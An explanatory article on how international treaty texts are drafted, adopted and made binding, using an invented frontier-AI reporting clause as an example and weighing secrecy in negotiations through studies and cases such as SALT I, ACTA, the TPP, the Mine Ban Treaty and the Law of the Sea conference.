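# Secret drafting of binding international AI treaty texts under deadline pressure

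## How a treaty text is drafted and becomes binding

A treaty is a written agreement between states or international organisations that is binding under international law. Governments have used treaties to cap missile numbers, lower tariffs and phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and some now want one for artificial intelligence (AI). The finished document rarely shows who chose its final words, when, or who was able to watch. The plenary, the meeting of all participating states, formally adopts the text, but the disputed sentences often come from a drafting group, a smaller body that writes or revises the text for the plenary. Such a group may meet without the public, without observers (states or organisations that attend the talks but have no part in the decision) and even without some of the participating states.

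Most of the law on this process is in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force in January 1980 and has 119 parties, including China. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. That matters less because the US government accepts much of the convention as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states follow them as law, whether or not they joined the treaty. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, an entry in a database of trade-related treaties, describes the convention as a codification of customary law, though lawyers dispute this for particular articles.

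Apart from provisions on who may represent a state, the convention's rules on making a text start at adoption. They do not cover who writes the first draft, who sits in the drafting group, how much notice a delegation gets of new wording, or whether anyone keeps minutes. Negotiators settle these matters themselves, in rules of procedure or by habit.

### From the mandate to a clean text

Talks open with a mandate, the decision that sets out what a negotiating body must produce and by when. The chair, the secretariat, or a group of experts then writes a first draft, or a single government brings one it has already prepared. Delegations propose changes, and the secretariat puts square brackets around the words they have not yet agreed on. Midway through a hard negotiation, more than half the words on a page can be in brackets.

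Take an invented clause for a treaty on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Developers build these systems in training runs, long computations that adjust a model to very large amounts of data, and the negotiators want governments to hear about the biggest runs. After a week the clause looks like this:

> Each Party [shall] [should] require every developer under its jurisdiction to report to [the Secretariat] [its national authority] any AI training run [, including later fine-tuning,] that uses more than [10²⁵ operations] [10²⁶ operations], [at least 30 days before the run begins] [within a reasonable time].

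The sentence contains five disputes. "Shall" creates a duty, while "should" only recommends. The reports would go either to an international secretariat or to each state's own regulator. The two figures are compute thresholds, the amount of computation used to train a model that triggers reporting. One is ten times the other, so far fewer companies would have to report under the higher figure. The words on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, may be kept or deleted. The timing would be set either by a fixed date before the training run or by a phrase that each government can interpret for itself.

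Two options on each of five points give 2⁵ = 32 possible clauses. A plenary of 150 delegations cannot talk through 32 versions of one sentence, and a whole treaty may contain hundreds of brackets. So the chair hands the clause to a drafting group, which comes back with this:

> Each Party shall require every developer under its jurisdiction to report to its national authority any AI training run that uses more than 10²⁶ operations, within a reasonable time.

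The delegations that wanted a firm duty got "shall" but conceded every other point. Reports stay within each country, the higher threshold applies, fine-tuning is no longer covered, and the text sets no date. Someone who saw only the clean version might think the clause was strong, because only the bracketed drafts show that the group gave up most of what "shall" was meant to enforce.

Such trades usually remain conditional until the talks end. Under a common working rule, no delegation has agreed to anything until it has agreed to everything, so a government that conceded a point on fine-tuning can in principle withdraw the concession if it loses on inspections or money.

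### Adoption, and the point at which bargaining stops

The plenary then adopts the text. Article 9 of the Vienna Convention, which the Dutch government publishes in English in Overheid.nl's *Verdrag van Wenen inzake het verdragenrecht* (1969), sets two rules for adoption. By default, all the states that took part in drawing up the text must consent. At an international conference, two thirds of the states present and voting are enough, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. If 150 delegations attend, 30 abstain, and the rules of procedure treat an abstention as not voting, 80 of the remaining 120 votes are enough to adopt the text.

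Many conferences choose a different rule, usually consensus, which means adoption without formal objection. Consensus is slightly weaker than unanimity, since a delegation that dislikes a text can stay silent and let it pass, but in practice it still gives each participant a veto. The results can differ greatly from those of majority voting. In October 2026, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to a Red Cross statement in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A month later, in a Geneva forum that works by consensus, supporters of a binding treaty could not get a mandate to negotiate one.

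Adoption fixes a treaty's content, and a separate step, authentication, closes the text. Under Article 10 of the convention, negotiators establish the text as "authentic and definitive" by whatever procedure they have agreed on. If they agreed on none, their representatives do it by signing or initialling the text, or by signing the final act of the conference that contains it. Ordinary bargaining over wording legally ends at this point, and no delegation can reopen a sentence on its own. States can still correct an error by agreement, or they can amend the treaty, which is a new negotiation with its own formalities. If the treaty allows it, a state may also attach a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies a provision for that state alone.

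In practice, a treaty text tends to become hard to change before it is legally final. Once a drafting group has returned a clean text, a delegation that reopens one clause invites every other delegation to reopen another, and the whole compromise may collapse. The plenary still has the legal power to change the words, as does each state under a consensus rule, but using that power has become much harder politically. A government that was outside the drafting group therefore receives the text when it is hardest to change.

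### From signature to entry into force

Once the text is fixed, each state must still consent before it is bound. Article 11 lists the ways to consent: signature, an exchange of documents, ratification, acceptance, approval, accession, or any other agreed means. Under Article 12, a signature alone can bind a state if the treaty provides for it or the negotiators intended it, and under Article 13, two governments can bind themselves by exchanging letters. For most large multilateral treaties, a representative signs and the state later ratifies (Article 14), normally after approval at home. A state that did not sign can accede (Article 15). Ratification takes international effect when the state exchanges, deposits or notifies its formal instrument (Article 16), so a favourable vote in a national parliament does not by itself bind the state.

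At this stage, legislators can approve the text, refuse it, delay it or ask for reservations, but they cannot rewrite a sentence that a drafting group settled two years before. Article 17 also lets states accept only part of a treaty, or choose between alternative provisions, where the treaty or the other parties permit it. When negotiators cannot agree on bracketed wording, drafters sometimes keep both options and let each party choose.

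Signature has some legal effect even before ratification. Under Article 18, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. The same duty applies to a state that has ratified a treaty not yet in force, as long as entry into force is not unduly delayed. The scope of this duty is disputed. A signatory of the invented AI treaty would not yet have to collect reports, but if it ordered its developers to destroy all records of past training runs, other signatories could reasonably argue that it had breached Article 18.

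The last stage is entry into force. Under Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, each treaty sets its own date and conditions, and drafters commonly require a minimum number of ratifications. If the treaty doesn't specify any, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented to be bound. A few technical clauses, such as those on how states ratify and who keeps the original, apply from adoption because they are needed before then. States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. For a state that joins later, the treaty normally takes effect on the day the state's consent is established.

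### Texts that look like treaties

Diplomats produce many documents that resemble treaties but have no legal force. A document is a treaty if the states meant to create obligations under international law, regardless of its title or any ceremony. Under Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an agreement can be a treaty "whatever its particular designation". To judge what the states intended, lawyers look at the verbs, any clauses on ratification and entry into force, and the circumstances. Governments can misjudge their own documents. In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, held that the minutes of a 1990 meeting, signed by the foreign ministers, were a binding international agreement. Bahrain's minister had maintained that he never meant to commit his country legally, but the Court based its decision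 on the commitments in the text.

A political declaration records what governments say they will do. It is much easier to sign than a treaty because a government that ignores it may damage its reputation but does not break the law. *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026), a report in the Ecuadorian newspaper Expreso, covers the Delhi Declaration on AI, which 88 countries signed in February 2026. Seventy states had backed the text by 20 February, and disagreement over the final wording extended the summit by a day. The United States and others joined after the drafters added a clause making the guidelines voluntary and non-binding. A declaration can also contain demanding terms when reluctant states stay out. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, launched in September 2026, included mandatory testing and a possible UN body to verify compliance. *AI rules cannot be a US-China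 duopoly* (2026), an opinion article in the Indian newspaper The Tribune, points out that neither the United States nor China signed it.

Recommended elements, usually written by experts, are a step closer to a treaty. They list what an agreement might contain before anyone has decided that there will be one. The Geneva experts on autonomous weapons reached consensus on such elements before the review conference of November 2026 but did not determine their legal nature, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, argued that the elements could serve as a basis for negotiations and asked for one year to negotiate a binding protocol.

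A mandate to negotiate is an instruction to write rules and contains none itself. Delegations still fight over it word by word, because narrowing the mandate narrows the treaty before drafting begins. At that conference, some delegations objected to the verb "negotiate", as the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak reported in *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The version they accepted directs the experts to "elaborate" an instrument (Yeni Şafak's word is "develop") over two years and to recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or another declaration.

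Some understandings between governments are not written down. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told an interviewer in November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). The Vienna Convention covers only written agreements. An oral agreement can still have legal force under Article 3, but a government that wanted to rely on this one would first have to prove what the two presidents said.

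### What a court can read afterwards

Parties to a treaty eventually disagree about what some of its text means. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter starts in good faith from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and any side agreements that all the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter also considers what the parties later agreed about the treaty and how they have consistently applied it.

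A court may use preparatory records (*travaux préparatoires*) only under Article 32. These records include successive drafts, proposals, minutes and the chair's explanations. The court may use them to confirm a meaning it has already reached, or to determine the meaning when the ordinary method leaves it ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result.

Suppose a developer trains a model just below the threshold in the invented clause and then fine-tunes it well past that threshold. The clean text does not mention fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the developer must report. If the bracketed draft survives, a court can see that the words "including later fine-tuning" were considered and then dropped, but not why. The group may have rejected the idea, or it may have thought the words superfluous because any further training obviously counts. Only a record of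 what the delegates told each other would settle the question, and a closed group that keeps no minutes leaves no such record.

In *Qatar v. Bahrain*, the International Court of Justice had to decide in 1995 whether minutes agreed in 1990 allowed Qatar to bring the dispute to the Court on its own. An early draft of the minutes would have let either state do so, but the negotiators replaced that wording with a vaguer reference to "the two parties". Bahrain argued that the change required both states to act together. The Court answered that the drafting record was fragmentary and had to be used with caution, and that dropping the earlier wording did not prove agreement on its opposite. It relied on the text and ruled that it could hear Qatar's case.

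Article 32 deliberately makes negotiating records secondary. This can be defended because states that join later took no part in the talks, and because negotiators who know that a court may read their remarks will start addressing the court. A missing record matters little if the treaty's words are clear. But groups working against a deadline often reach agreement by choosing unclear words, such as "within a reasonable time", and the record is most useful for interpreting those. Without it, each government has only its own private notes, which other parties have no particular reason to trust.

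### AI in December 2026

States have concluded one binding convention devoted to AI, the Council of Europe's, which centres on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In late October 2026, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* did not show it as in force and listed 21 signatories but only one of the five required ratifications, the European Union's. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons continue without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The United States and China agreed in September on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue, according to CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but have announced no treaty text. As of 4 December 2026, no negotiation on the text of a binding treaty for frontier AI is publicly known, though private talks would leave little trace. Singapore has suggested a UN framework convention on AI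 safety, a treaty of general duties that later agreements would fill out, according to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*. In late November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to "begin discussions" on a common framework for AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on AI on 15 December, which Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes as a way to build support for a wider dialogue in May 2027.

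## Secrecy in negotiation and the arguments for and against it

In January 1918, US President Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". A year later he settled the main terms of the peace with Germany in private with the prime ministers of Britain, France and Italy. Governments have since accepted publishing treaties more readily than negotiating them in public. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them, but no such rule covers the negotiations. A party to an unregistered treaty cannot rely on it before a UN body.

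### What negotiators hide, and from whom

"Secrecy" can mean four different things in a negotiation, and they keep out different people.

Sometimes governments hide the talks themselves. Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization did this in Norway in 1993, when news of the meetings alone would have caused an uproar. Hidden talks exclude the public, legislatures and other states, and usually most of the negotiators' own colleagues, including the experts who would otherwise check the wording.

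More often, the talks are public knowledge but only some people may attend. Closed talks can exclude observers and even some participating states, as well as the press and the public. Campaign groups observing the negotiation of the Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, were shut out of the hard drafting.

Governments can announce talks but keep the drafts confidential, so a member of parliament may know the date and place of every round without knowing what the text contains. Governments often let advisers they have chosen read the draft, but not other outsiders. The reverse is often true at UN climate talks, where the secretariat puts successive drafts online but many of the small groups that revise them meet in private.

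Finally, participants can seal the record after they sign, so that the public can read the treaty but not the drafts or the minutes. Judges, governments that join later, and officials who take over from the negotiators cannot read them either.

### Why privacy should make agreement likelier

The argument for privacy is that changing position in public is politically damaging. If a minister has promised never to accept foreign inspectors and then accepts them, opponents at home will call it a surrender. Yet governments want different things and can rarely agree unless some of them give something up. If negotiators can make concessions in private, they are likely to make more of them and reach more agreements.

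In *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004), the political scientist David Stasavage modelled the effects of secrecy on negotiation using game theory, which works out what each person would rationally do given what the others are likely to do. In his model, negotiators act for constituents who are unsure whether their representative is on their side. If the constituents can watch the talks, a negotiator can prove loyalty by refusing to budge, even when a compromise would serve them better. If they see only the result, the negotiator gains nothing by looking tough during the talks. Stasavage therefore expected open talks to produce more rigid positions, more polarised debate and more frequent breakdowns. He also recognised that secrecy makes it harder for people to hold officials accountable.

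Fingleton and Raith reached a similar result in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, but in their model constituents doubt their negotiator's skill at judging what the other side will accept. When constituents can watch the bargaining, unskilled negotiators bargain more aggressively than they would in private, in the hope of appearing skilled.

Both results depend on their assumptions, and *Open- versus closed-door negotiations* reaches a different one by assuming that only one of the two negotiators represents a constituency. In closed talks, the constituents can only approve or reject the final deal, but in open talks they can also walk away after seeing an offer refused. This makes the other side less likely to refuse, so the negotiator with the constituency can demand more. The result complicates the case for privacy, since a government may take a public position precisely because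 it will be hard to abandon.

*Deliberation behind closed doors* (Naurin, 2007) studied business lobbyists to test a hope common among theorists of democracy, that people who must speak in public will drop selfish demands and appeal to the common good. Naurin asked lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm how they would act in set scenarios, and compared their answers with previously confidential lobbying letters.

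In *Public deliberation — a contradiction in terms?* (2006), Naurin reports that industry lobbyists stressed their own group's interests more in public than in private. He traces theorists' disagreement about openness to different assumptions about the audience. Those who favour openness imagine citizens who want to hear what would be good for everyone, while those who favour privacy imagine constituents who have already decided what they want and expect their representative to fight for it. The lobbyists behaved as if their audience were constituents of this kind.

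Naurin also found that even in the most secret meetings, successful lobbyists argued their case and did not trade threats and promises. His article *Backstage behaviour?* therefore agrees with negotiation theory about the effect of an audience, but concludes that explaining what happens in private requires the theory of persuasion. If officials can change their minds on the merits, some agreements need fewer concessions than the argument for privacy assumes. However, lobbyists do not make the decisions, and Naurin doubted how far the results would apply to people who do.

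If privacy is as useful as its defenders think, we should expect negotiators to talk privately elsewhere when their formal meetings are opened to the public. Naurin called this "leakage" and proposed to test for it in the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate. He quoted Margot Wallström, vice-president of the European Commission, who said that the most important compromises now happened at lunches and dinners.

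*Negotiating with your mouth full* (Kleine and Huntington, 2024) later counted the informal breaks, when nobody takes minutes, in the Council's meetings from 1990 to 2019. Ministers took many more of these breaks over time, particularly at lunch, and often used them for controversial subjects. The breaks varied with transparency reforms and with ministers' worries about hostile mobilisation at home, especially by Eurosceptic parties. *How lunch breaks reduce transparency and help EU leaders reach agreement* (Kleine and Huntington, 2024) also concludes that these lunches make agreement easier. The link with reforms is a correlation, and it is better evidence that ministers want privacy than that privacy improves what they agree on. It also suggests that opening a meeting can leave less of a record, because a closed meeting with minutes leaves more behind than a lunch. Critics of Sweden's long-standing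 rule on public access to government papers have similarly complained that officials write less down and historians have less to work with.

A larger gap in the argument for privacy is that parliaments and voters who took no part in the negotiations must often accept the treaty later. Secrecy may only postpone the dispute with them until nobody can change the text.

### Who pays for a private deal

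The argument against privacy is that negotiators answer mainly to the people who can see what they do, while people who cannot see it may still be harmed by it. A private deal is therefore likely to favour those in the room. A defender of privacy can answer the first claim with Naurin's evidence, because the people who watch most closely are often organised interests and not the general public. Against the second claim, a defender can point out that no country has to join a treaty, although a treaty between other states can still divert a country's trade or set a standard it later has to meet.

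Disputes at the World Trade Organization (WTO) offer a way to measure who gains from secrecy. A government that complains about another's trade barriers must first hold private consultations with it. If they settle, they may tell the other members almost nothing. One notice of a settlement between Hungary and Croatia was a single sentence long. If they do not settle, a panel can hear the case and publish its findings, which are usually hundreds of pages long.

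WTO rules require the defendant to give every other member the same concessions it gives the complainant. Both parties have a reason to cheat, because the defendant wants to open its market as little as possible and the complainant does not want to help its competitors. Before the WTO existed, Japan responded to American pressure over beef by creating a product category that only the United States exported and lowering its barriers for that category alone.

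Kucik and Pelc (2015), in *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, looked for evidence of such deals in trade statistics. For 242 disputes over goods, they tracked the defendant's imports of the disputed products for five years after the dispute ended. They compared imports from the complainant with imports from other members, controlling for the size of each economy and how much each had sold before.

The article's model estimates that after a private settlement, a complainant sells about $750,000 a year and another member about $484,000. The complainant's advantage is therefore 55 percent, although the article's text gives 68 percent. After a public ruling, the advantage was about 4 percent, which could be due to chance. The United States and the EU gained about as much from private settlements as other complainants did, which is evidence against the results merely reflecting power.

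The contrast between settlements and rulings is less firm than it first appears. On a logarithmic scale, the complainant's advantage was 0.43 after a settlement and 0.06 after a ruling, with standard errors of 0.18 and 0.14. The difference of 0.37 has a standard error of about 0.23, so it narrowly misses statistical significance even at the 10 percent level. Disputes that settle early may also differ from those that do not, though Kucik and Pelc checked for this and found no sign that it explained the result. Parsons and colleagues reran the analysis in 2022 with the original data and code. The entry for Kucik and Pelc in FORRT's online atlas of replications is inconsistent, since it counts six of seven claims as reproduced but marks two as not reproduced.

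Kucik and Pelc also examined the effect of other members sitting in on the consultations as third parties. Like earlier researchers, they found that third parties make a settlement much less likely. But when there was a settlement, members outside the consultations did better if a third party had taken part. With one third party present, their average sales rose from $1.9 million to more than $3.5 million. The third party did not need a large stake in the product. Its presence alone seems to have discouraged a deal tailored to the complainant.

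Kucik and Pelc blame the secrecy of the outcome more than the secrecy of the bargaining. This limits how far their findings apply to treaties, because outsiders can usually read a finished treaty. The findings apply more directly to side letters and private assurances, and perhaps to technical clauses whose effects outsiders cannot work out from the text.

### SALT I

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of 1969 to 1972 (SALT I) are a useful test of secrecy because the United States ran a hidden negotiation alongside official talks that the press knew about but could not attend. The official talks with the Soviet Union opened in Helsinki in November 1969 and later alternated between Helsinki and Vienna. Gerard Smith, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led a delegation of diplomats, military officers and weapons specialists.

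Meanwhile Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, was meeting the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in Washington. Soviet leaders followed both sets of talks, while the American delegation knew only about its own.

By the end of 1970 the official talks were stuck. The Soviet Union wanted to limit anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles, first. The United States refused to limit defences unless the Soviet Union also stopped adding offensive missiles. Between January and May 1971 Kissinger and Dobrynin worked out a compromise in which the two governments would concentrate on an ABM treaty but agree on some offensive limits at the same time. Nixon announced it on 20 May, and Smith learned of it only just before then.

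The compromise did not settle whether the offensive limits would cover submarine-launched missiles, which Smith's delegation had proposed to include. When Dobrynin raised the question, Kissinger indicated that the United States could accept either answer. The Soviet Union was building missile submarines quickly, so it chose to leave them out. The American military then insisted on including them, and Kissinger had to win back a point that Smith's delegation had never conceded.

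He did so on a secret trip to Moscow in April 1972. Even the US ambassador there did not know about the visit until it was nearly over. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, accepted a high limit on submarine missiles of up to 950 launchers on 62 modern submarines, compared with 710 on 44 for the United States. Critics in Washington, including Smith, thought the Soviet ceiling was close to what Moscow would have built in the next five years anyway.

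Several points were still open when Nixon arrived in Moscow for a summit on 22 May. Kissinger negotiated them there with the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and with Leonid Smirnov, who ran the Soviet arms industry. Smith and his experts stayed in Helsinki and exchanged cables with Moscow. On 26 May the leaders reached agreement and decided to sign that night, which left the two delegations a few hours to finish the documents in Helsinki and fly to Moscow with them. In his memoir, *Doubletalk* (1980), Smith complained that a single presidential aide had taken on the resources of the whole Soviet leadership.

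One phrase from those days shows why the experts mattered. The United States wanted to stop the Soviet Union from putting much larger missiles into its existing silos, the underground shafts from which land-based missiles are launched. The two sides agreed not to increase the dimensions of a silo by more than "10–15 percent", but the wording left unclear whether this allowed an increase in depth, width or both. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so making it 15 percent deeper increases its volume by 15 percent, making it 15 percent wider increases the volume by 32 percent (1.15² ≈ 1.32), and doing both increases it by 52 percent (1.15³ ≈ 1.52). In 1979 the successor treaty, SALT II, limited the increase in volume to 32 percent. By then the Soviet Union had deployed a new missile, the SS-19, which was much larger than the one it replaced. American critics accused Moscow of exploiting a loophole,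 though the two sides had also failed to agree on what counted as a "heavy" missile, and the Soviet negotiators had never accepted the American definition.

The summit produced two main agreements. The ABM Treaty limited missile defences and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of offensive missile launchers for five years while the two governments negotiated a fuller agreement. Both sides kept the land-based launchers they had already built or were building, about 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The freeze did not cover bombers or the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was ahead in both. The Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, but both governments said they would continue to observe it while they negotiated SALT II.

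The hidden channel clearly helped to break the deadlock of 1970, but it may not have been necessary. The Soviet Union badly wanted an ABM treaty and might have accepted the same link in the official talks. Those talks were already closed to the public, so the extra secrecy mainly protected Kissinger from other parts of his own government, which might have objected or leaked. This advantage is real but differs from the one in Stasavage's model, where negotiators hide from the people they represent.

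Secrecy also caused problems inside the government, because Kissinger kept out the people most likely to notice that submarines were missing from the compromise. Nixon also privately assured Brezhnev that the United States had no plans to use its right to replace some old land-based missiles with additional submarine missiles, and Congress learned of this only in 1974. The unequal numbers in the Interim Agreement had already troubled many senators. When Congress approved the agreement in 1972, Senator Henry Jackson secured an amendment asking the president not to accept lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union in any future treaty. The amendment constrained the negotiators of SALT II.

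### Two trade agreements with confidential drafts

In 2008, the United States, the EU, Japan and a few other governments began formal negotiations on the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA), which was meant to strengthen rules against counterfeit goods and copyright infringement. They left out Brazil, China and India, although they hoped other countries would join later. They kept the drafts hidden from the public but eventually had to take the text to a parliament.

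Drafts of the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) leaked despite the secrecy of the negotiations. WikiLeaks published a discussion paper in 2008, and a full draft leaked in March 2010. That month the European Parliament, which had recently gained the power to veto EU trade agreements, voted 633 to 13 for a resolution that criticised the secrecy. The negotiators released an official draft in April. By then many people knew the agreement through leaked proposals, including one that suggested cutting off internet users who repeatedly infringed copyright. The final text did not contain that proposal, but opponents kept attacking it, and the European Commission struggled to persuade them that the agreement no longer posed that threat.

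The EU and 22 of its member states signed ACTA in January 2012. Large protests followed in many European cities, and on 4 July the European Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. ACTA needs six ratifications to enter into force, and only Japan has ratified it. Secrecy contributed to the defeat, but opponents also objected to the substance, and activists had just learned from an American campaign against two copyright bills that they could win. Still, secrecy had helped the negotiators finish a text that the Parliament would not accept, and had denied them several years in which they could have found out that it would not.

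Twelve Pacific countries, including the United States and Japan, negotiated the Trans-Pacific Partnership (TPP), a much broader trade agreement, under similar rules. They agreed to keep their negotiating papers confidential until four years after the agreement entered into force, or after the last round of talks if it never did. In Washington, members of Congress could read the draft in a secure room but could not take copies away. Several hundred official advisers, most of them from business, could see and comment on parts of it. This comes close to the unequal access for different interests that critics of privacy fear.

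WikiLeaks published the draft intellectual property chapter of the Trans-Pacific Partnership in November 2013 and several other drafts later. The governments released the full text in November 2015, a month after concluding the talks and three months before signing. People therefore had time to read it before it was signed, but hardly any chance to change it. Both main candidates in the 2016 American presidential election opposed the agreement, and President Trump withdrew from it in January 2017. Fear of losing jobs to cheaper imports probably contributed more to the American rejection than the secrecy of the drafts did.

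The other eleven governments then kept most of the text but suspended 22 provisions, many of them on intellectual property, and the revised agreement entered into force in December 2018. Several of these provisions had been American demands. The other governments had apparently accepted them in return for access to the American market, and saw no reason to keep them once that access was gone. All twelve governments had taken part in the original negotiations, so the secrecy of the drafts cannot explain how the gains were divided among them, and bargaining power is a better explanation. Secrecy may have affected who benefited within each country, but that is harder to tell from the suspended provisions.

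### A ban drafted with campaigners present

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans states from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel landmines, which explode when a person steps on or near them. Its supporters had first sought a ban in a UN forum that worked by consensus, so states that wanted to keep mines could block it. In October 1996 the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a treaty banning the mines.

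Austria wrote the first draft of the Mine Ban Treaty and circulated it widely. Governments discussed it at meetings in Vienna, Bonn and Brussels before the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, attended those negotiations as an observer that could speak but not vote. Its members could also tell journalists which governments were trying to weaken the text. The rules allowed adoption by a two-thirds majority if consensus failed.

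The United States joined the 1997 negotiations on the landmine ban late and asked for changes, including an exception for mines in Korea and a long delay before parts of the ban took effect. With campaigners watching, other governments would have found it embarrassing to accept these changes. They gave the United States an extra day to find a compromise, but the talks failed and it withdrew its proposals. The conference adopted the treaty without them on 18 September. In December, 122 states signed the treaty, and it entered into force in March 1999.

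Stasavage's argument fits this case fairly well. Governments negotiating in front of an audience held their positions, and a possible compromise with the United States broke down. But this did not stop the treaty, because its supporters could adopt it without the United States. They got a clearer ban but gave up US participation. If the talks had required consensus, negotiating in the open might have produced no treaty.

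Openness was only one reason for the outcome in Oslo. The voting rule kept any single government from blocking the text, and many opponents had stayed away from the start. Some of the diplomacy was also private. A small group of friendly governments planned much of the process among themselves, and President Clinton spoke privately by telephone with the Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, during the last days in Oslo. Campaigners had access to the room where governments adopted the text, but not to every conversation about it.

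China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States, which together held most of the world's stockpiled mines, never joined the treaty. It still affected some of their behaviour, since trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped and the United States went years without using them widely. In 2025, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five members that border Russia (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) gave notice that they were leaving.

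## Drafting groups, chairs and the single negotiating text

The governments that banned landmines started from a single Austrian draft that most of them already supported. The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea (1973–1982) had neither advantage. Its delegates had to decide how far from the coast a state's authority extends, who may fish where, which ships may pass through narrow straits, and who may mine the deep seabed. *The Negotiating Process of UNCLOS III*, a lecture outline by Koh, the Singaporean diplomat who was the Conference's last president, lists 164 participating states and 25 agenda items. The delegates began with many rival proposals and no preparatory text.

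### Why large conferences draft in small groups

If 140 delegations each speak for five minutes about one clause, a single round takes nearly twelve hours. Four delegations need only twenty minutes, which leaves them time to answer one another.

As chair of the talks on the financial terms of seabed mining, Koh reduced the number of participants from about 140 delegations to a group of about 30 experts, and then to four negotiators. One was from the United States. The others, from Argentina, Mauritius and Pakistan, represented the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries that by then had more than 100 members. The Conference had opposed smaller negotiating groups, so Koh and other chairs relied on informal, private ones.

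Aguilar (1976), in *Report by Mr. Andres Aguilar M., Chairman of the Second Committee*, explained how he chose the members of such a group for the committee that dealt with coastal waters, straits and the continental shelf. He balanced opposing interests and regions, and added several delegations whose positions made them likely to help find a compromise. On fishing rights, the opposing blocs preferred to choose the members themselves. They named 20 states in equal shares and jointly picked a 21st to preside. *The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea* (Stevenson and Oxman, 1975) describes an informal group of legal experts from some 40 countries, chaired by the Norwegian minister Jens Evensen, that met every day during the 1975 session in Geneva.

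A chair who picks conciliatory delegations may get a text sooner, but their agreement does not commit anyone else. In 1976 one of Aguilar's small groups met eight times on the right of landlocked states to reach the sea. Njenga of Kenya, who chaired its final meetings, told the committee which points he thought most participants had accepted. One transit state and several landlocked countries immediately expressed reservations. Aguilar wrote that he could not hide his disappointment.

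Two years later the Conference adopted a more open rule, which appears in the United Nations records of the 1978 session. Each negotiating group would start with the countries principally concerned, but any other participant could join with the same status. The rule formally answered the complaint about exclusion, but a government still needed a delegate to send.

### The single-text procedure

Negotiators usually start with rival drafts, or with one merged draft that has the many disputed passages in square brackets. A single negotiating text is one draft, usually the chair's, that all parties amend instead of proposing their own. *Getting to Yes* (1981), a negotiation handbook by Roger Fisher and William Ury, made the method widely known.

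The chair asks each government what it needs and why before asking for wording. In negotiations over the invented clause on reporting AI training runs, one government insists on 30 days' notice before a run, and another refuses to give any. When the chair asks why, the first says it wants time to check the developer's safety precautions, and the second says it fears that rivals will learn its companies' plans. These reasons are easier to reconcile than the two demands.

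The chair then writes a draft. It might require the developer to file a confidential notice with its own national authority before the run, and the authority to inform other governments afterwards. The chair shows this to both sides and asks what is wrong with it, without asking either to accept it. The first government may object that a notice is useless if nobody reads it, so the next version requires the authority to review each notice within two weeks. The chair keeps collecting criticism and redrafting until any further change that helped one side would hurt another side more. The chair asks every government to accept or reject the whole text only after that.

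Criticising a draft is politically easy because it concedes nothing. Governments make their concessions once, at the end, when they can see what they get in return. But the procedure also shifts the burden of persuasion. In a bracketed draft, a delegation's wording stays until the delegation gives it up. If the chair leaves that wording out of a single text, the delegation has to persuade others to restore it. The final decision adds to the pressure, because each government must then compare the text with what it would get if the talks failed, rather than with the treaty it would have written itself.

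### The Law of the Sea text of 1975

At Caracas in 1974, Aguilar's committee sorted its proposals into a paper on the "main trends", which gave alternatives on almost every issue. Lake's *Report on the Third Session of the U.N. Conference* describes how the next session, in Geneva, was deadlocked for six weeks before the delegates handed the drafting to the chairs, which gave them a draft convention to show for the session.

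On 18 April 1975 the Conference asked the chairs of its three main committees to write a single text each. The first part of the United Nations' *Informal Single Negotiating Text* (1975) is dated 7 May, nineteen days later. The chairs had no instructions on substance. They could choose among the existing proposals or write their own (United Nations, 2014).

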